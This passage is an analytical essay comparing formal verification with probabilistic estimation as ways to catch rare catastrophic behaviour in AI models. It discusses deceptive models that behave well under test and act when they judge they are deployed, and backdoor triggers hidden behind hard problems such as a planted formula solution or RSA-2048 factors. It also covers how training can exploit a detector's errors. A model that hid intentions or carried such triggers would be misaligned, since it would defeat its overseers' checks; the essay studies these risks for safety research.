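Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers proved that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would run as designed, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions. Harm is also hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so even a perfect record of what a chatbot said wouldn't show whether it had misinformed anyone.

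Translating instructions from ordinary language into formulas doesn't solve this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that the translations usually follow the rules of the formal language but often have the wrong meaning. For example, a formula might forbid an agent from paying accounts that aren't on an approved list but let it edit the list. A proof based on that formula would be correct but give false assurance, because the agent could add any account to the list and then pay it.

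*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach by pointing out that a world model can be true without being exact. A model that specifies only that the temperature stays below 50 may be enough to prove a system safe. This is soundness applied to the world instead of to a network, and it has the same drawback. The paper gives the example of a test for dangerous DNA. The test would check whether any protein that a virus could make can interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If none can, the virus can't infect people. But the test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and nobody can yet carry it out.

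In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving DNA safe, as some have proposed, would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He thinks a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Rowhammer, a hardware attack, shows how a proof can fail when the model doesn't match. Rapidly changing the memory cells on either side of a protected cell can change the protected cell too, even though this is impossible according to the circuit diagram. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses this example to argue that no proof could settle how a superintelligence will behave.

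Supporters have two ways to reduce their dependence on the model. One is to monitor the system in use and switch to a cautious backup when observations stop fitting the model. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks the model, although a critic of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replied that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The other way is to prove less. For instance, while an advanced controller runs a power grid, a verifier can check only that for the next two steps a simpler controller could still take over and bring the grid back to safety, which avoids having to prove that the advanced controller is safe in general.

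This works for systems people understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots. Specifying safety for natural language looks intractable, even according to the same defence of the approach, and most of the worry about hidden behaviour is about language models.

### When the answer is always yes

Using the detector C as the specification avoids expressing harm as a formula. "C never returns 1" is a precise property of a network, but it is probably false for every capable model, including harmless ones.

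Language models usually choose each token at random, with probabilities from a softmax, which never gives any token zero probability. So unless the developer removes unlikely tokens, every possible text, including the most harmful, has some chance of appearing. Always choosing the most likely token avoids this but leaves the problem of unusual inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Some of them will probably confuse M into giving a harmful answer, or lead it to give a harmless answer that C mistakes for a harmful one. Image classifiers have this weakness, and the Alignment Research Center expects that detectors may have it too.

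A better verifier wouldn't help, because it can't prove that a model never triggers C if the model can. It would correctly report that a harmless model and a dangerous one can both trigger C.

The natural alternative is to prove an upper limit on the probability of dangerous behaviour. Martinez Suñe, answering Dickson, points out that guaranteed safe AI doesn't require a failure rate of zero, since the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. A weaker kind of proof shows only that a calculation would reach a valid bound if it ran for long enough. Until then, its figure may be too low, for example because the calculation hasn't yet found one of the ways the system can fail.

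A proved upper bound on the probability of dangerous behaviour would be the ideal guarantee, but the best proved bounds so far are for networks with a few hundred neurons and failure rates of around one in a hundred. For a large language model, a sound method is likely to return "between 0 and 1". That range is correct both for a model that fails once in a thousand runs and for one that fails once in a billion, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

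In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a commenter made this objection about interval bounds on language models. Omohundro's side replied that branch and bound and AI theorem provers can tighten the bounds, but that bounding a transformer may not be worth trying. They suggested instead requiring the AI to write an ordinary program or a simple controller for each dangerous task, along with a proof that it is safe. The commenter thought this would be hopelessly uncompetitive if required for every dangerous use. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that hand-checkable software won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so some risk from the networks would remain.

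### Where the provable-safety programme stands

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes how AI and the proof assistant Lean can handle the long mechanical part of an argument, while people check only whether the short statement at the end is the right one. Specifying what to prove is still difficult. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) points out that proofs connect a program to its specification, not the specification to the world.

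Safeguarded AI, the largest public programme, has moved in the same direction. Funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, it set out in 2024 to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Nora Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that such agreement now looks less likely in time. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. Secure software would limit what a dangerous AI could do, but it provides no evidence about whether a particular network is dangerous.

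One of the more ambitious proposals, from Goldhaber and Omohundro, was to design a mechanical lock and prove that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that nobody would verify such a design and make at least three copies by the end of 2026. The supporter later put the chance of success below 10%, because no relevant project had started.

### Why a rough estimate might be enough

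The Alignment Research Center is most concerned about deceptive models, which behave well in tests so that they can cause harm later. A deceptive model has to recognise when people are testing it, and it will occasionally mistake a test for real use and do something catastrophic. These mistakes may be too rare for any practical number of tests to reveal. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, similarly argues for studying low probability estimation because a system trying to escape supervision may misbehave only in the rare cases where supervision will predictably fail.

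A harmless model, by contrast, has almost no chance of carrying out a catastrophic plan by accident, because such plans are complicated. If a deceptive model mistakes a test for real use once in 10¹² tests, and C catches one in a million of its harmful actions, C flags it with probability 10⁻¹⁸ per test. If a harmless model would have to make 20 unlucky choices in a row to carry out the plan, each with an independent probability of one in a thousand, it would do so with probability 10⁻⁶⁰. We could still tell which model was deceptive even if each estimate were wrong by a factor of a trillion in either direction.

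An error of a factor of a thousand, like some in the tests on language models, would then hardly matter. But those tests compared tokens within one harmless model, at rates no lower than 10⁻⁹. They don't show how large the errors would be at 10⁻¹⁸, or whether a deceptive model and a harmless one would have similar errors.

The gap also depends on the detector C having almost no false alarms. Suppose odd but harmless outputs trigger C once in 10¹² inputs. C then flags the harmless model at a rate of 10⁻¹² and the deceptive model at a rate of 10⁻¹² + 10⁻¹⁸, a difference of one part in a million, which no rough estimate could detect. The Center acknowledges that the method would fail if false alarms were more common than a deceptive model's mistakes.

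*If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligence built with current knowledge would cause disaster by default, not once in a trillion runs. If that is right, measuring rare failures is still useful for models that hide their intentions during tests, but a low estimated failure rate shouldn't reassure anyone about a system far beyond what the detector can analyse.

### A trigger behind a hard problem

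Accurately estimating a failure probability is at least NP-hard in general, and the trigger for a failure can be one of the hard cases. In the Center's example, a model acts catastrophically when its input satisfies a logical formula F made of clauses with three literals each, such as "a or b or not c". A random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. Treating F's C clauses as independent gives a probability of (7/8)ᶜ that the input satisfies them all.

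Looking at the formula's structure can improve on this. Suppose 20 clauses all contain the variable a, and otherwise have no variables in common. If a is true, which happens half the time, it satisfies all 20 at once. If it is false, each clause still has a 3/4 chance. The true probability is therefore

½ + ½ × (3/4)²⁰ ≈ 50.2%,

while (7/8)²⁰ is only 6.9%. An estimator that notices the shared variable gets the right answer without trying any inputs.

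A formula is harder to deal with when its solution leaves no such sign. With 100 variables and 600 random clauses, the independence estimate is 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵. There are about 10³⁰ possible inputs, so a random formula almost certainly has no solution, and the estimate is a sensible average over all such formulas. But if someone first picked a secret input and then chose only clauses that it satisfies, the true probability is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 8 × 10⁻³¹, about 50,000 times the estimate. Although both probabilities are tiny, anyone who knows the secret input can set off the trigger at will.

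A sound method would not certify this model as safe. But it might well also fail to certify a model with a random formula, because proving that a large formula has no solution can be as hard as finding one.

Hard problems also limit how an estimator can describe activations. Suppose a function either returns 0 on all of a million inputs, or returns 1 on exactly one of them and 0 on the rest. The two cases are equally likely, and nobody can feasibly determine which holds. The sensible estimate of the function's average is one in two million. But if the estimator describes the activations by a distribution that some real distribution of inputs would produce, it can give an answer above zero only when some input makes the function return 1. Since it can't determine whether such an input exists, it will generally have to answer zero.

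The alternative is to allow combinations of activations that no input produces. This fails for a network that checks its own work, like the earlier one that computes a value twice, because the estimator assigns some probability to the check failing even though no input makes it fail. The Alignment Research Center considers layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed partly for this reason. It suggests estimating directly from properties such as moments. No single distribution needs to have all of these properties, as long as there is no known contradiction among them.

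### Can the training history reveal the trigger?

The Center's main answer to hard triggers is that an estimator doesn't need to solve every hard problem. If training selected the formula because it has a solution, then some process that used no more compute than training had access to that fact. A second process running alongside training could record it. This process would start by treating the network as random and update its estimate as training adds structure. It would track the correlations that training selected and treat the rest as chance.

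Winer described the resulting plan in 2026. Researchers would monitor training for new structure, turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model to lower the estimate. The plan builds on the matching sampling principle, which remains a conjecture, and no one has carried out the whole plan on a trained network.

In 2025, a former ARC researcher objected, among other things, that even simple questions look impossible to answer this way. One example is how likely a chatbot is, when prompted with ten random dictionary words, to write at least a hundred words that end with a particular threat. An estimator would have to add up all the countless unlikely ways the chatbot could reach that ending. If the chatbot can search the web while it writes, the answer also depends on what it finds there.

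ARC's usual reply is that the estimate needs to be only as good as what the model, or the training process, "knows". The critic spent a year at ARC and could not work out what this means. If it means extracting a deceptive model's belief about when it will have a chance to act, then the task is eliciting latent knowledge, the older unsolved problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Propagating distributions through the layers doesn't obviously help with that, because the belief is in a single run in which the model makes its plans.

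A model could behave well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody can yet factor. Their appearance would show that computing power had reached a certain level. A random guess at one of the primes has a probability far below 10⁻³⁰⁰ of being right, so the trigger adds practically nothing to any estimate of the probability of dangerous behaviour over inputs that a developer could generate. Training to reduce that estimate would therefore have no noticeable effect on the trigger.

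In this example, the training history contains the test but not the primes that would pass it. We might learn from the history that the model checks for a factorisation and does something catastrophic if the check succeeds, which would be enough reason not to use the model. We can't learn how likely the primes are to appear, because that depends on future mathematics and computers, so the useful output would be a description of the mechanism rather than a probability. The Center recognises that its current methods would miss triggers of this kind, and hopes that later ones could take account of any information the model has about future inputs.

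### Errors that training selects for

An estimate that is accurate on ordinary networks can become misleading when people use it to choose between networks. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models that all have a true failure rate of one in a million. The estimator is typically wrong by a factor of ten, equally often in each direction (the base-10 logarithm of its error is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The lowest of the 1,000 estimates will typically be about 1,700 times too low. The developer would choose that model and believe that it fails less than once in a billion runs, though it is no safer than the others.

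If the true rates also typically vary by a factor of ten, choosing the lowest estimate does help. The chosen model's true rate is typically about one in 200 million, while its estimate is one in 38 billion. On a logarithmic scale, half of the apparent improvement is real.

Gradient descent makes far more choices than a single pick from 1,000 estimates, and it exploits the estimator's errors when that lowers the estimate more easily than making the model safer. With a sound bound, choosing the lowest of 1,000 values is harmless because each one is still an upper limit. Training on a sound bound favours networks that are easy to bound, which reduces ordinary accuracy, as seen in certified training.

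In the scheme that Neyman and colleagues describe, an attacker searches for a distribution D that raises the probability that C flags the model M, while training changes M to lower that probability. If both use an estimate of the probability, the attacker favours distributions where the estimate is too high, and training favours weights that make it too low. A developer could then correct failures that don't exist and miss real ones.

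Winer argues that mechanistic estimators should resist this better than behavioural tests do, because the estimators break a network into pieces too simple to be deceptive and combine terms that have no known relationship, so that the pieces can't "conspire". This is still a hope, and training against an estimator could create the relationships it assumes are absent, as with the hidden trigger whose twentieth activation was the product of the others.

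A developer can avoid some of the problem by using the estimator only as a final test, not during training. But anyone who retrains a model until it passes is still selecting models by the estimate, like the developer with 1,000 models.

### When the inputs change

An estimate of the failure probability holds for one distribution D, but people may use the model on another, D′. If no input is more than R times as likely under D′ as under D, the failure probability can grow by at most a factor of R. For example, if an accurate estimate under D is 10⁻¹² and R is a million, the failure probability under D′ is at most about one in a million.

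This helps little against an attacker. If D draws 20 tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, a user who always sends one particular prompt makes that prompt about 10⁹⁴ times as likely as it is under D. A sound bound over all 20-token prompts would hold whichever of them users sent. This is the clearest advantage of reasoning about sets, if anyone can obtain a useful bound over a set that large.

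The Alignment Research Center suggests two ways to choose a better D. Adding noise to the training inputs makes the distribution wider, so it is more likely to include dangerous inputs, though many of them will be unrealistic. Alternatively, testers can build a process that generates realistic attacks, often with the help of other AI models. This process is itself a distribution, so testers can estimate the probability that it would ever produce a failure, instead of running it and hoping to see one. The former ARC researcher doubted that this is feasible, because people would have to describe a large family of realistic inputs on which the model might misbehave without being able to name a single input on which it does.

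Even a perfect analysis of the network can't establish facts about its users. Suppose a chatbot turns dangerous when a message is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 test messages. Multiplying the three frequencies, as if the properties were independent, gives a rate of 8 × 10⁻¹². But hostile people may well write messages with all three properties, in which case the true rate could be as high as two in 10,000, or 25 million times the estimate. This correlation comes from how people write, and the network's weights may not encode it.

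ARC accepts this limit and aims only to match what the model has learned about its inputs. That may be enough to compare models or detect a deliberate plan, but not to predict how often an ordinary product will fail in use, because training usually doesn't require a model to represent how often some chance combination will make it misbehave.

### A missed danger or a false alarm

Which method is more useful also depends on the consequences of its mistakes. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous. An estimator flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. A sound verifier never passes a dangerous model, but its bounds are so loose that it passes only 5% of the harmless ones.

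| Test result | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No test | 1% |
| The estimator flags the model | 8.3% |
| The estimator doesn't flag the model | 0.11% |
| The verifier proves the model safe | 0, if the specification is right |
| The verifier can't prove the model safe | 1.05% |

A failed proof hardly changes the odds that a model is dangerous, because nearly every model fails. A flag from the estimator raises those odds a good deal, and the absence of a flag lowers them a good deal. These results affect the decision only if releasing a dangerous model is between about 11 and about 890 times as bad as withholding a harmless one. Below that range, the developer should release even a flagged model, and above it, the developer should withhold even an unflagged one.

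For an irreversible catastrophe, the ratio might be a million or more. An estimator with the same false alarm rate could then justify a release only if it missed fewer than about one dangerous model in 11,000. Checking that miss rate by experiment would require a large collection of deceptive models that resemble the real ones. A proof would justify release at any ratio, but in this example the verifier produces a proof for fewer than one model in 20.

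False alarms can do harm even when they don't lead a developer to abandon a model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to tasks being completed safely. An estimate that would never justify a release by itself can also help a developer choose between models or decide where to look more closely. Estimation suits these decisions because a wrong guess does little harm, while the greater harm from a wrong release favours proof.

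The right guarantee therefore depends on the question:

| Question | Guarantee that answers it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does it never happen? | A sound bound over every allowed input | The specification misses a kind of harm, or the bound is too loose to prove anything |
| Does it happen at most this often? | A proved upper bound on the probability, or a statistical limit from sampling if the rate isn't too low | The inputs in use differ from the assumed distribution |
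| About how often does it happen? | Sampling for common events, and an accurate estimate for rare ones | The estimate misses a relationship, with no sign that it has |
| Which of two models is worse? | Estimates whose errors are smaller than the gap between the models, or sound bounds that don't overlap | Training has selected one model for a low estimate, or the detector's false alarms hide the gap |
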